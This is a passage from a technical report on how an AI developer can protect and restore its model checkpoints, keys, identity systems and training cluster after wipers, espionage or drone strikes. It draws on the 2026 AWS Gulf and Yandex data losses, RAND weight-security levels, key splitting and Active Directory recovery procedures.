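The last schedule, NCSC's own example, is cheap and reaches back furthest, but the newest clean copy may be from a month before the intruder arrived. Weekly copies would save about 12 more days of work on average, worth $12 million to the imaginary developer, for an extra $16,800 a year. They pay for themselves if the chance of having to go back that far is above 0.14% a year. Daily copies for the older period would save only another three days, and would pay for themselves only if that chance were above about 10%. The third schedule is therefore the best of the four for checkpoints, and a developer worried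 about longer intrusions could add a few monthly copies.

If a spy was already inside when a training run began, the longer backup locks are mainly useful for finished models, code and data from before the intrusion. Most of these take up much less space.

AWS's special vault has a minimum lock of seven days. A developer that put hourly checkpoints in it would have to keep 168 of them at a time, at $564,480 a year, instead of the six in the earlier schedule. Hourly checkpoints should go in ordinary write-once storage with a shorter lock.

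A lock that is too long is also dangerous, because nobody can reverse it. If an engineer means to lock one checkpoint for 144 days and enters 144 years, the company must pay about $480,000 in storage charges unless it closes the account. An intruder could do the same deliberately, since in S3 any account that can set a lock can also extend it. The store's policy should therefore set a maximum period as well as a minimum.

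### Duties to erase data

Storage that a company cannot delete from may conflict with its obligations to erase data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased without undue delay, and a company normally has one month to respond to a request. A publisher may also withdraw a dataset, or a court may order the company to destroy it. In compliance mode, staff can't delete the locked data until the lock expires.

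A locked backup can keep data that the company is obliged to delete, which is a serious problem if the lock lasts for years but a much smaller one if it lasts 30 days. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, accepts that erased data may remain in a backup for a limited time if the company does not use it for anything else. Data-licensing contracts can allow the same delay. The company should therefore set the length of each lock by the type of data. Code, model weights and training-run records can have long locks, while raw personal data should have a 30-day lock.

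A single 30-day lock is too short for a dataset the company uses for years, so an event hold works better. The hold stays on each file while the file is in the current version of the dataset. When staff withdraw the file, they release the hold, and the vault can delete the file 30 days later.

The company also needs a deletion list of everything staff have erased since each backup, because restoring a backup would bring that data back. Staff should delete the listed items again before returning restored data to production. The list has to be in the vault too, or the same attack might wipe it. It can identify items by hash or record number, so it need not repeat the personal data.

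Another method is to encrypt each dataset with its own key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted, which leaves the encrypted file in place but unreadable. An attacker could destroy a backup the same way, so destroying a key should require the protections that the files would otherwise have, such as approval by three people and a delay of perhaps two weeks. That delay still leaves time to meet a one-month deletion deadline. The developer should not use this method for its own code and weights, where the ability to erase is of little use and the risk is just as high.

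Erasing a document from a dataset doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. If the law requires the company to delete or retrain such a model, both the locked checkpoints and the copies that serve customers are a problem. Whether weights count as personal data is legally disputed, and the company would face that question even without backups.

Some material is illegal to possess at all, so the company can't wait 30 days to delete it. The company should scan for such material before anything enters the vault. It can also put datasets of doubtful origin in a separate cloud account that holds nothing else. If a court orders their immediate destruction, the company can then close that account without losing its models.

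## Choosing where copies sit, and guarding them against theft

A retention lock stops an intruder from deleting a backup, but it doesn't protect the backup if the building holding it is destroyed. In 2026, two cloud providers, Amazon in the Gulf and Yandex in Russia, permanently lost some of their customers' data when drones struck their data centres. Keeping copies in several distant places is the obvious defence, but each copy gives a thief another place to steal the data from.

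### Amazon's losses in the Gulf

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. Christian (2026) points out in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that customers have to arrange any backup outside the region themselves.

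In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another struck near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Christian reports that two of the three UAE zones went down together. Bahrain lost one zone at first. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second went down in April and took the whole region offline.

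On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, or only in the Bahrain region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the Bahrain damage exceeded what Amazon's multi-zone services are designed to withstand. A customer could have lost all its data there even after spreading it over several zones, which is the standard precaution.

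According to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon said most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Amazon did not say how many. Some Bahrain customers presumably had weeks to copy their data out between the first failure and the second, but a company hit by a wiper would have no such warning. The imaginary developer's tier 1 assets, about 18 terabytes, would take 24 minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit link. Its 10 petabytes of raw data would take nine days, and longer if every other customer in the region was leaving too.

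The UAE and Bahrain are separate countries and separate Amazon regions, yet the same war reached both. A company that had kept its UAE data in the lost zone and its only backup in Bahrain would have lost both copies. Planners should therefore ask who could strike both sites, rather than rely on the provider's division into regions. They should also consider how the data would travel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that Iran threatened in October to target undersea cables as well as data centres if fighting resumed. A remote copy is most useful near chips that the developer could rent, because restoring it then doesn't depend on a cable across a war zone.

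Christian describes bank, hospital and government customers that had to wait out the disruption because they were not allowed to move their data abroad. An AI developer may face similar rules on personal data, and possibly export controls on its weights. It should find out in advance which assets may go abroad. In a large country, it can often avoid the problem by using a distant region in the same country.

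### Yandex's losses in Russia

Ukrainian drones attacked several Yandex data centres between 8 and 11 October, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that they hit three of the company's six data centres, each in a different town. Training machines were also at risk. The Council on Foreign Relations places Yandex's three supercomputers in the data centres that were hit, and the company later moved all three machines elsewhere.

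In November, Yandex announced it had restored access to 97.16% of customer data in its cloud. It blamed the permanent loss of the other 2.84% on badly damaged equipment and a lack of customer backups on its platform. It said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

Yandex did not say how much data this was, how many customers it affected or how it had calculated the percentages, according to EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026). Meduza's rough estimate, based on the cloud business's 2025 results, is 100,000 terabytes. The percentage appears to cover the whole cloud, including sites that no drone reached. If half the data was in the three damaged centres, about 5.7% of the data there is gone. The loss was also uneven across customers. Those whose only copy was on a burnt disk lost everything, but others with data on those disks may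 have had copies outside Yandex, and so lost less than Yandex did.

The claim that backups saved 100% of the data benefits the company, which provides backups and would rather blame the losses on its customers than on its buildings. Customers who make backups are also likely to be careful in other ways. Still, if the claim is true, the backups probably helped, because it would otherwise be a strange coincidence for all of these customers to escape such a large loss. The figure doesn't include the backups' locations, but many must have been away from the damaged equipment.

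Yandex now backs up new virtual machines by default, though customers can opt out, according to Открытые системы's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных* (2026). The company has also opened new availability zones at undisclosed locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. A large data centre is hard to hide for long, much harder than a box of tapes in a rented safe.

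Both cases are evidence only about physical attacks. Keeping a backup far away doesn't protect it from an attacker with a stolen administrator account, so it also needs a separate account.

### Three copies and one shared cause

Suppose a developer has three copies of a model, and each has a 10% chance of being lost in a given year, independently of the others. (The figure is unrealistically high, to keep the arithmetic readable.) The chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of a single event that destroys every copy at once. If c is the chance of that event, p the chance of losing each copy separately and n the number of copies:

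chance of losing everything = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

With three copies, the chance of losing all of them is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. The shared cause makes a total loss 51 times as likely as the 0.1% chance without it.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| One copy, exposed to the shared cause | 14.5% |
| Two copies, both exposed | 6.0% |
| Three copies, all exposed | 5.1% |
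| Ten copies, all exposed | 5.0% |
| Two copies, one of them out of reach of the shared cause | 1.5% |
| Three copies, one of them out of reach | 0.6% |

Two well-separated copies are safer than ten exposed ones, so a company with ten exposed copies would do better to spend money on moving one of them than on adding another.

The most obvious way to lose several copies at once is to keep them in the same region. Keeping them all with one provider is also a risk, because even copies in different regions depend on that provider's management systems and on its willingness to keep the customer's account open. Giving one administrator access to every copy creates the same risk, even if the copies are at different companies.

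Software can also ruin every copy. A flaw in a storage product may damage all the files the product stores, and the developer's own copying program is just as dangerous. If that program silently leaves out the optimizer state, no copy will have it. Losing an encryption key also makes every copy encrypted with it useless, even if the copies are in three different countries.

To check for shared causes, staff can list the region, provider, administrators, software and key that each copy depends on. For each entry, they then cross out every copy that relies on it. If no copy is left, a single event could destroy the asset. The test takes an afternoon, and staff should repeat it whenever somebody changes a login system or moves a backup.

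### The case for fewer copies

RAND (2024) considered the same question with a focus on secrecy. Its report on securing model weights sets out five security levels, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the last. Level 1, which is meant to stop amateurs, has little bearing on the number of copies.

| Level | Intended to stop | Advice on copies of the weights | Consequence for backups |
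|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Keep weights on servers only, and centralize them on a few monitored systems | The vault must be one of those systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use a small number of central locations; have several people approve each new full copy; let at most 20 people make copies | Hourly copying needs approval in advance |
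| 4 | Leading state-backed groups | Use isolated sites, each of which may hold a copy, with network output capped at perhaps 5% of the weights' size a year | A 2-terabyte model would take 20 years to leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use a completely isolated network, and provide no way to recover a lost key | Whoever loses the key loses the copy |

The argument for this advice is strong because a thief needs only one copy, and nobody can take back a stolen one. The model is therefore no safer than its least protected copy, and each extra copy adds risk. If each readable copy has a 2% chance of theft in a year, independently of the others, a company with five copies has a 9.6% chance of losing at least one. RAND also worries about "break glass" accounts, which give certain staff emergency access to secrets and bypass many of the usual defences. A recovery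 team's accounts are of this kind.

Some of RAND's experts held that weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about whether output caps were effective or worth imposing. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve level 5.

The Gulf example and the arithmetic above both support keeping more copies. A company that aimed only for secrecy could end up keeping its model in one heavily guarded building, where a single drone or fire could destroy it. RAND's levels 3 and 4 do permit several locations, and level 3 includes a procedure for authorizing new full copies. NIST's more recent draft on AI cybersecurity supports extra copies more strongly, since it calls for protected backups.

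Estimating the cost of losing a model and the cost of having it stolen helps a developer decide how many readable copies to keep. The imaginary developer would lose $90 million if its best unreleased model disappeared. Suppose theft of the same model would cost it $1 billion, about 11 times as much. An extra readable copy is then worth keeping only if it lowers the chance of losing every copy by at least 11 times as much as it raises the chance of theft.

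A second copy that the shared cause can't reach lowers the chance of total loss from 14.5% to about 1.5%. That 13-point drop justifies up to 1.2 points of extra theft risk, and a well-run vault should be able to stay below that. A third such copy lowers the chance of total loss by only another 1.3 points, so it justifies no more than 0.12 points of extra theft risk. The billion-dollar figure is a guess, and it excludes any harm to the public if a dangerous model is stolen. That harm is RAND's main concern and another reason to stop at two. The developer should keep one readable backup outside its cluster and encrypt any others so that nobody on site can read them.

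RAND describes each Level 3 approval as covering a predetermined number of copies, so a developer could reasonably approve the vault and its schedule once and require a new approval for any change. Taken literally, Level 3 would require several people, including a senior executive, to approve 24 copies a day.

### Splitting the key among five people

A thief can't use an encrypted copy without its key, so the key is what needs protecting. If only one person holds it, they might lose it or sell it. Giving the whole key to five people makes loss very unlikely but theft much easier.

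The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way round this in 1979. A computer turns the key into five shares, any three of which are enough to reconstruct it, while two reveal nothing. The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. The computer treats the key as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and calculates

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

The five shares are f(1) to f(5). If s is 7, a is 3 and b is 2, they are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The holders of the first three can recover the key by calculating 3 × f(1) − 3 × f(2) + f(3), which is 36 − 63 + 34, or 7. Any other three shares work with a similar formula. Two shares aren't enough, because a parabola can be drawn through those two points and any value of s. Real systems use remainders after division by a very large prime number, so that two shares don't even narrow down the possibilities.

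Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of losing a share and a 5% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others. With a three-of-five split, the key is lost if at least three shares are lost, and stolen if a thief gets at least three.

| Shares needed | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that the key is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 (five complete copies) | 0.001% | 23% |
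| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.003% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.3% | 0.02% |

Splitting a key among five people, any three of whom can rebuild it, is a good compromise. Requiring four of seven protects better against both loss and theft, but it means finding two more trustworthy people and bringing four together in an emergency. The odds of theft with a three-of-five split are the same as if an attacker had to deceive three of five approvers, but approval rules depend on software that an intruder might control, while no administrator can override the mathematics of a split key.

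A single event can also destroy several shares. If there is a 5% chance of an event that destroys all five, for example because every holder saved their share on a company phone, the chance of losing the key rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. It is better to keep each share on paper in a safe. No building should contain more than two shares, because a burglar cannot use two, and a fire that burns two leaves three, which are enough to recover the key.

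The computer that combines the shares is a weak point because it holds the whole key. If an intruder has a 2% chance of being on that machine, the chance of theft rises to 2.1%, about 18 times the figure in the table. Staff should combine the shares on a clean computer that has never been on the company network.

When a holder leaves, the company can issue five new shares of the same key, using new random numbers. Old and new shares can't be combined, but three old ones would still reveal the key, so the company has to destroy at least three of the old set. If it suspects that somebody already has three, it must encrypt the backups again with a new key. This doesn't protect an encrypted copy that a thief has already taken.

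The company therefore still has to guard the encrypted files. RAND relies on the size of frontier models to make theft slow and noticeable, but a thief who has already taken an encrypted tape unnoticed needs only the key to decrypt the model, possibly years later. The risk shrinks as newer models overtake the stolen one.

A split key may also conflict with RAND's level 5, which rules out any alternative system for retrieving keys. A developer that follows that wording strictly would forgo the split key and accept that it might lose the copy for good. One could argue, though, that the five shares aren't an alternative system, because they are the only way to open the copy.

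### One readable backup and two sealed ones

Making a backup should not require three people to meet every day. With public-key encryption, a public key encrypts the data and a separate private key decrypts it. Only the private key has to be split among the key holders. The machine making the copies needs only the public key, so it can encrypt a checkpoint but cannot decrypt it afterward.

The vault, not the training cluster, should seal each checkpoint. An intruder in the cluster could seal junk or use the wrong public key, and nobody would find out until the five holders tried to restore the file. If the vault tests each checkpoint before sealing a copy, the distant copies are at least as trustworthy as the near one. The holders still need to practise opening a sealed copy, perhaps every three months.

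The imaginary developer could then keep its ordinary vault in a distant region of its main provider's cloud, a sealed copy at a second provider, and a sealed tape in a safe somewhere else. The ordinary vault has its own key, which does not depend on the five holders.

| Event | Vault | Sealed copy at second provider | Sealed tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cluster's region is destroyed | Survives | Survives | Survives |
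| The main provider fails or closes the account | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| An intruder steals a production administrator's account | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A flaw in the main provider's storage software damages files | May be lost | Survives | Survives |
| The holders lose three shares of the split key | Survives | Unreadable | Unreadable |

In every row, at least one copy survives, and the vault is the only extra place where anybody can read the weights. RAND's level 3 forbids third-party services from accessing the weights. A second provider that stores an encrypted file without the key arguably complies, though a cautious security team might insist on keeping the file on the company's own disks.

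Cloud companies often charge for data that leaves their networks. At an assumed five cents a gigabyte, sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to the second provider costs $700, so weekly copies cost $36,400 a year and daily ones $255,500. Daily copies would save three days of repeated work, worth $3 million, but only if the cluster and the vault were both lost. The extra $219,100 a year makes sense only if the chance of losing both is above about 7% a year, so weekly copies are enough.

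A developer working at level 4 could not send these copies over a network because of the cap on output, but it could still transport them physically. A sealed checkpoint fits on one 18-terabyte tape, which two employees can drive to another isolated site with the approvals that RAND requires for any new full copy.

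## Restoring logins and administration from a separate system

To restore a checkpoint, an engineer has to log in to the backup console, which checks the login against the company's identity system. If an attacker has wiped the identity system, somebody has to restore it first, through the same console. An emergency password might get around this, but it is probably stored in the company's password manager, which also relies on the identity system.

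| To use this | Staff first need |
|---|---|
| Backup console | A login from the identity system |
| Identity system | A restore through the backup console |
| Password manager | A login from the identity system, and a restore if the attacker wiped it |

Machines can be locked out too. A storage server accepts requests only from machines with a valid certificate or key, and the attacker may have wiped the service that issues them. Even a wrong clock can stop a login, because Active Directory by default allows the clocks on two machines to differ by no more than five minutes.

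Microsoft's *Recovering Your Active Directory Forest* gives the example of servers that need Active Directory to unlock their encrypted disks over the network when they start. If staff need one of those servers to restore Active Directory, they cannot unlock its disks.

Restoring a login system can itself require a login, so a company needs recovery materials that staff can reach without one, such as a password on paper or a backup disk they can plug in by hand. Microsoft advises keeping old administrator passwords for as long as the backups from the same period are valid, because a restored directory accepts only the passwords that were in use on the day of the backup.

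### Restoring Active Directory

Active Directory organizes accounts into domains, and one or more domains that trust each other form a forest. Each domain normally has several controllers, which copy changes to one another. Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* gives the procedure for rebuilding a forest from backup:

1. Shut down or unplug every controller that can accept changes, even if it seems healthy. One that is still running could pass the intruder's changes to the restored directory.
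2. Restore one controller in each domain from a trusted backup, with its network cable unplugged. Start with the forest's root domain, which contains the most powerful administrator groups. If the data turns out to be damaged, try another backup.
3. Delete the records of all the other controllers, so that the restored one doesn't exchange data with them if somebody switches them back on.
4. Change the passwords of all administrators and of the directory's own internal accounts.
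5. Connect the restored controllers to each other on an isolated network and check that they copy data correctly before connecting them to production.
6. Back up the restored controllers, then install new ones that copy the directory from them.

Active Directory's internal krbtgt account needs two password changes. When a user logs in, Active Directory issues a ticket and protects it with krbtgt's password, so an intruder who has copied that password can forge a ticket for anybody. Active Directory stores the account's last two passwords, so it takes a second change to remove the stolen one.

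Staff also have to skip some account numbers. Active Directory grants permissions to an account's number rather than its name. If somebody joined the company after the backup, the restored directory has no record of their account, but files elsewhere still grant access to its number. The next new employee could get that number and inherit the access. Microsoft therefore instructs staff to advance the counter that assigns these numbers by 100,000.

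Microsoft suggests using a backup from a few days before the failure. That works for an accident, but the median intruder in Mandiant's investigations had been inside for two weeks. Restoring an older backup does less harm than returning to an older checkpoint, because the company loses only recent accounts and settings, and staff have to change their passwords anyway. But Active Directory backups expire, typically after 180 days, when the directory stops keeping track of deleted accounts. If a spy had been inside for 122 days, some clean backups would still be within that limit, but after a year there would be none.

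*Remediation of Active Directory Tier 0*, from the French government's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, covers the security side of recovering a hacked forest, which the older edition of Microsoft's guide did not. It describes a "trusted core", the systems whose compromise would cast doubt on everything else. This core includes the directory, the administrators' computers and the system that manages virtual machines. For a company that wants to take back full control, ANSSI recommends reinstalling all the machines in the directory's part of the core, because an intruder on an administrator's laptop could steal the new passwords from its memory. A company in a hurry can instead remove only the access that investigators have found, but this leaves a greater risk that the intruder will return.

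ANSSI also recommends a "pivot", an isolated domain controller on which staff clean the directory before new controllers copy it. After a wipe, the controller restored from backup can serve as the pivot. ANSSI wants all domains in a forest cleaned at the same time, because an intruder who still controls one can use it to get back into the others.

### What Microsoft can restore in a cloud directory

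Many companies keep some or all of their accounts in Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud directory. Microsoft runs the servers, so the customer has no domain controllers to restore there. But an intruder with administrator rights can still delete accounts and change the rules for who can log in.

Entra had no built-in backup until 2026. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) reports that a preview appeared on 19 March. The service has since become generally available, and Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that Microsoft extended the backup history from five days to seven. The service makes a daily copy, and Microsoft says that not even the most powerful administrator can delete the copies or turn the service off.

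| What the intruder damaged | What staff can do |
|---|---|
| Settings of a user, group, application or login rule | Return them to a daily copy from the past week |
| Users, groups or applications, by ordinary deletion | Restore them from the recycle bin within 30 days |
| The same objects, by permanent deletion | Create them again |
| Accounts that Entra copies from the company's own Active Directory | Repair them in Active Directory |
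| Mailboxes, files and cloud servers | Use other backups |

Permanent deletion is the most serious gap, because an intruder with enough rights can empty the recycle bin. Microsoft recommends requiring an extra login check before anyone can permanently delete something. Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices* also advises customers to export their settings regularly to a store outside the directory. The backup service can't load these exports, but staff can use them as a guide for rebuilding. A rebuilt group has a new internal identifier, so staff must correct every rule and application that refers to the old one.

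Seven days of backup history is too short to cover many intrusions. Microsoft's product roadmap entry *RM567885* (2026) lists a 30-day version planned for December 2026. That would cover the median intrusion but not most espionage, so the company should keep the exports in the backup vault for months.

Before restoring, staff can use the service to compare a backup with the current directory, which may reveal accounts the intruder created. Microsoft estimates that reversing 500,000 changes can take up to 30 hours. Someone with a suitable administrator role has to start the restore, so the company still needs a way to log in.

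### An isolated identity system

For that login, Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that exist only in the cloud directory and don't depend on the company's own servers. Their administrator role should be permanent. Many companies grant such roles for a few hours at a time, after somebody approves, and Microsoft describes how they can lock themselves out when no approver has an active role. Each emergency account needs a hardware key, a small device that proves the user's identity when plugged in. The company should keep the keys in fireproof safes at separate sites, and every use of an account should trigger an alert.

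An intruder who has become a full administrator can delete the emergency accounts too. Those accounts work well if the company has locked itself out or a phone network is down, but after an attack the company needs a second directory that the intruder cannot reach. This can be a small, separate cloud organization for the recovery team, and the backup vault should accept logins only from that organization.

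Members of the recovery team should have different accounts and hardware keys from those they use every day. The recovery directory must not have a trust link that lets it accept logins authenticated by the production directory. Microsoft likewise advises keeping emergency access to the cloud independent of emergency access to on-premises systems.

The team also needs clean laptops that have never been enrolled in the company's ordinary device manager, because a mass wipe like the one at Stryker would reset any that were. It should keep a printed runbook next to them, with step-by-step instructions, the addresses of the servers, the locations of the safes and the phone numbers of suppliers. Staff need a messaging service that doesn't use company email or logins, and a way to recognize each other on it, such as a code word, because the intruder might join the conversation.

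None of this is expensive. Eight laptops at $2,000 each and 20 hardware keys at $50 each would cost $17,000. The imaginary developer, which loses $1 million for each day of delay, would recover that cost if the equipment shortened the delay by 25 minutes.

### Logins in a training cluster

A repaired office directory does not give engineers control of a training cluster, which has its own credentials.

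| Credential | What it controls | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler key | Whose name each job runs under | Put a new key on every machine during reinstallation |
| Container platform's certificate authority | Which machines and administrators the platform accepts | Create a new authority and issue new certificates |
| Management controller passwords | Power and startup of each server | Change them all from an isolated network |
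| Cloud root account | The whole cloud account, including its closure | Log in with the key from the safe, then replace the key |
| AI agents' access tokens | Whatever each agent's owner has allowed | Cancel them all, and issue new ones last |

Slurm, a widely used scheduler, commonly relies on one secret key shared by every machine. Machines with the old key can't communicate with machines that have the new one, so engineers have to change the key on all of them together. Reinstalling the whole cluster is a convenient time to do this.

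Administrators of Kubernetes, the container platform, often log in with certificates that last a year. Kubernetes cannot cancel an individual certificate before it expires, so if an intruder has copied one, staff have to replace the certificate authority that signed it. Restoring the platform's database also restores its stored passwords and permissions, including any the intruder added.

A management controller is a small computer on a server's main board. It can switch the server on and load new software even if the disks are blank, so it is useful both to an engineer rebuilding the cluster and to an attacker. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs with eight in each server has 2,048 of these controllers. Changing their passwords by hand would take 171 hours at five minutes each, so the team needs a tested script and an offline list of the existing passwords. If the controllers normally check logins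 against the central directory, each one also needs a local password. Staff should reload the controllers' own software from a trusted copy, because reinstalling the server's operating system does not replace it.

A cloud root account is usually tied to an email address, where the provider sends password resets. If that address is on the company's own mail system, an attack that takes down the mail, as the one on Beget did, also blocks the reset. The root account's address should therefore be on a separate mail service, under a domain name that production administrators don't control.

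AI agents with administrator rights are harder to lock out than people. An agent uses a stored token and can't press a button on a hardware key, and it may run all night. If its job is to keep servers matched to a saved configuration, it might undo the recovery team's work. *Backup, difference report, and recovery model in Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery* (2026) lists agents' identities among the objects that Entra backs up, so restoring the whole directory from an earlier backup may re-enable an agent that staff disabled after the attack.

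An AI developer's agents may use the company's own models, running on machines that the attacker has wiped. A company that relies on agents for most of its administration should make sure that people can follow the runbook without the agents.

### Second approval for mass actions

Three days after the Stryker attack, Microsoft (2026) published advice on securing Intune, its device manager. CISA endorsed it on 18 March and urged organizations to apply the same principles to other device managers. Both recommended limiting each administrator to the permissions their job requires and the devices they manage, using phishing-resistant logins, and requiring a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as wiping devices.

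Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains how Intune requires a second administrator's approval. The rule applies even to the most powerful administrators and to programs that send commands to Intune. After a colleague approves a request, the person who made it has to return and confirm it. Intune doesn't notify the approvers, so in an emergency somebody has to phone them. A request expires if nobody acts on it within three days.

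CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had listed approval by a second administrator as a countermeasure a year earlier. This protects well against an intruder with one stolen account, but poorly if the intruder can add a second account to the group of approvers. A company should therefore restrict changes to that group as tightly as it restricts the wipe command.

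Approval rules can also hinder a recovery. If a company requires approval for role changes before it has given the approvers the right role, nobody can approve giving it to them. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the rule, assign the role and create the rule again. It also recommends documenting an emergency route in advance and reviewing every use of it.

A cluster's operators could add a similar control to the system that reinstalls servers. For example, they could limit it to 50 servers an hour unless a second person approves more, as they would during a genuine rebuild. An intruder with one account would then need about 41 hours to wipe 2,048 servers, which would give staff a good chance of noticing.

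### Repairing the old directory or starting a new one

Repairing the existing directory keeps every account, group and permission, including undocumented ones that old programs need. A new directory starts without the intruder's hidden accounts, but staff have to move every user and machine into it.

How much to rebuild depends on what the intruder did. The lightest repair in Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* is to reset every password without restoring anything. This may be enough if an outsider obtained a copy of the directory but never used it to make changes. According to The Stack, cyber agencies from five countries say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) that removing the most determined intruders can require rebuilding the whole directory.

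The best technical argument for a new directory is that an intruder may have stolen the domain's backup key, which can decrypt the passwords and certificates that Windows encrypts and saves on each PC. Brown points out in *Critical Confusion* that Microsoft provides no supported way to change this key and recommends moving everyone to a new domain if it is stolen. The move takes several days for a simple company and several weeks or longer for a complicated one. Brown thinks a company should consider assuming the key was stolen whenever a skilled intruder has reached a domain controller, because the key is in the same database as the account passwords.

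That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the company has to finish the move before resuming work. The thief also needs copies of the encrypted files from the PCs, and staff can replace the passwords in those files. Most of an AI developer's valuable secrets are probably on Linux machines, which don't use the key. A repaired domain may be acceptable for a few weeks, but new secrets saved on its PCs would remain exposed for as long as the domain exists.

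Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* suggests a middle course, in which the company builds a small, clean directory and moves only its most critical users and systems there. This suits an AI developer well. Suppose repairing the old directory takes five days, moving all 3,000 employees to a new one takes 21, and setting up a new one for just the 60 engineers who run the cluster takes two. Starting with the engineers is three days faster than the repair, which saves the imaginary developer $3 million if the cluster is waiting only for logins. Other staff can use the repaired directory until they are moved.

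The new directory has to give each person the same user number as the old one. Linux records the owner of each file as a number, so if the numbers change, researchers may lose access to their own files and gain access to someone else's. With a list of names and numbers in the backup vault, administrators can assign the same numbers again.

### How directory recoveries fail

Practical 365 calls a lack of testing the most common failure of emergency access. For example, a company might lock the credentials in a safe and then change its login rules, perhaps to block every laptop that isn't registered with its device manager. The new rule also blocks the emergency accounts, but nobody notices because nobody uses them.

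Old instructions can cause the same trouble. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* recommends exempting at least one account from multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Microsoft's main guidance now describes multifactor authentication as mandatory and recommends a hardware key, so an account with only a password may no longer work. Microsoft advises testing the emergency accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the IT staff changes. The tester should log in, complete an administrative task, and check that the alert goes off.

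Companies also often join the backup server to the domain so that administrators can use their ordinary accounts. An intruder who controls the domain can then delete the directory's backups. A full backup of one controller might take 50 gigabytes, so 180 daily copies in locked storage would take 9 terabytes and cost $2,160 a year at the price assumed earlier. Companies should encrypt the copies, because anyone who steals a readable one can extract the administrators' secrets, and staff should be able to get the key without the directory.

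A successful restore can also restore the intruder's access. Removing unknown administrator accounts is not enough, because the intruder may have given an ordinary account permission to reset an administrator's password. ANSSI calls such chains of permissions "control paths" and recommends tracing and removing those that lead to domain controllers and privileged accounts. Staff can do this faster with a printed list of who should have administrator rights. Microsoft recommends rehearsing the whole forest recovery regularly, and these rehearsals are a good time to update the list.

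## Rebuilding the cluster in order, with time targets

Once the recovery team can log in again, it still has thousands of wiped servers to restore. Some of this work can be done in parallel, but some steps have to wait for earlier ones, so the company needs to know the order before it can promise a date.

### What has to come first

The team has to contain the attack first, to protect the rebuilt machines. It disconnects the cluster from the office network and the internet, disables accounts that the intruder may have used, and stops automatic restarts. This will probably come too late to save much. At Maersk, NotPetya crippled the network within seven minutes and did most of its damage within an hour, according to The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*.

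| Step | What must finish first |
|---|---|
| 1. Contain the attack | Nothing |
| 2. Open the isolated recovery environment | Nothing, if the company prepared it in advance |
| 3. Restore the management network and imaging servers | Steps 1 and 2 |
| 4. Check or rewrite each server's firmware | Step 3, and a check of the firmware files' signatures |
| 5. Reinstall the servers | Step 4 on that server, and copies of any disks that investigators need |
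| 6. Rebuild the shared storage | Step 5 on the storage servers |
| 7. Test the servers, then the network between them | Step 5 |
| 8. Reload the checkpoint and data | Step 6, and the choice of a copy to restore |
| 9. Resume the training run | Steps 7 and 8, and the engineers' logins |

An isolated recovery environment is a separate, trusted set of machines, accounts and networks where staff check restored systems before returning them to production. An imaging server installs an operating system on other machines over the network.

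The AI company Imbue built a cluster of 4,088 GPUs from bare machines, a task close to what a recovery team would face. Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model* explains that the company's engineers reached the servers' management controllers through a separate network. They set up one server through its controller, then used it to set up the rest. Without the separate network, someone would have had to visit each machine with a USB drive, keyboard and monitor. At 20 minutes per machine, 50 technicians would need about 83 hours to visit 12,500 machines.

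Imbue's imaging server also assigned network addresses, set the clocks and recorded which machine was which. In the first few installations, the clocks were so wrong that machines rejected the download sites' security certificates and couldn't install any software. If an attacker wipes such a server, the company loses all these functions at once, so the server's database and settings belong in the vault.

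Firmware is the built-in software of components such as network cards, drives and management controllers. The cloud company Crusoe has a tool that starts each server from a temporary system in memory, updates the firmware and then installs the operating system. *From the rack to ready* (Akesson and Panchasara, 2026) explains that the tool skips any component whose firmware is already the right version. This saves time in ordinary maintenance but is risky after an attack, because altered firmware can report a false version number. Staff should reinstall the firmware unless they have an independent way to verify it.

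### A timed example

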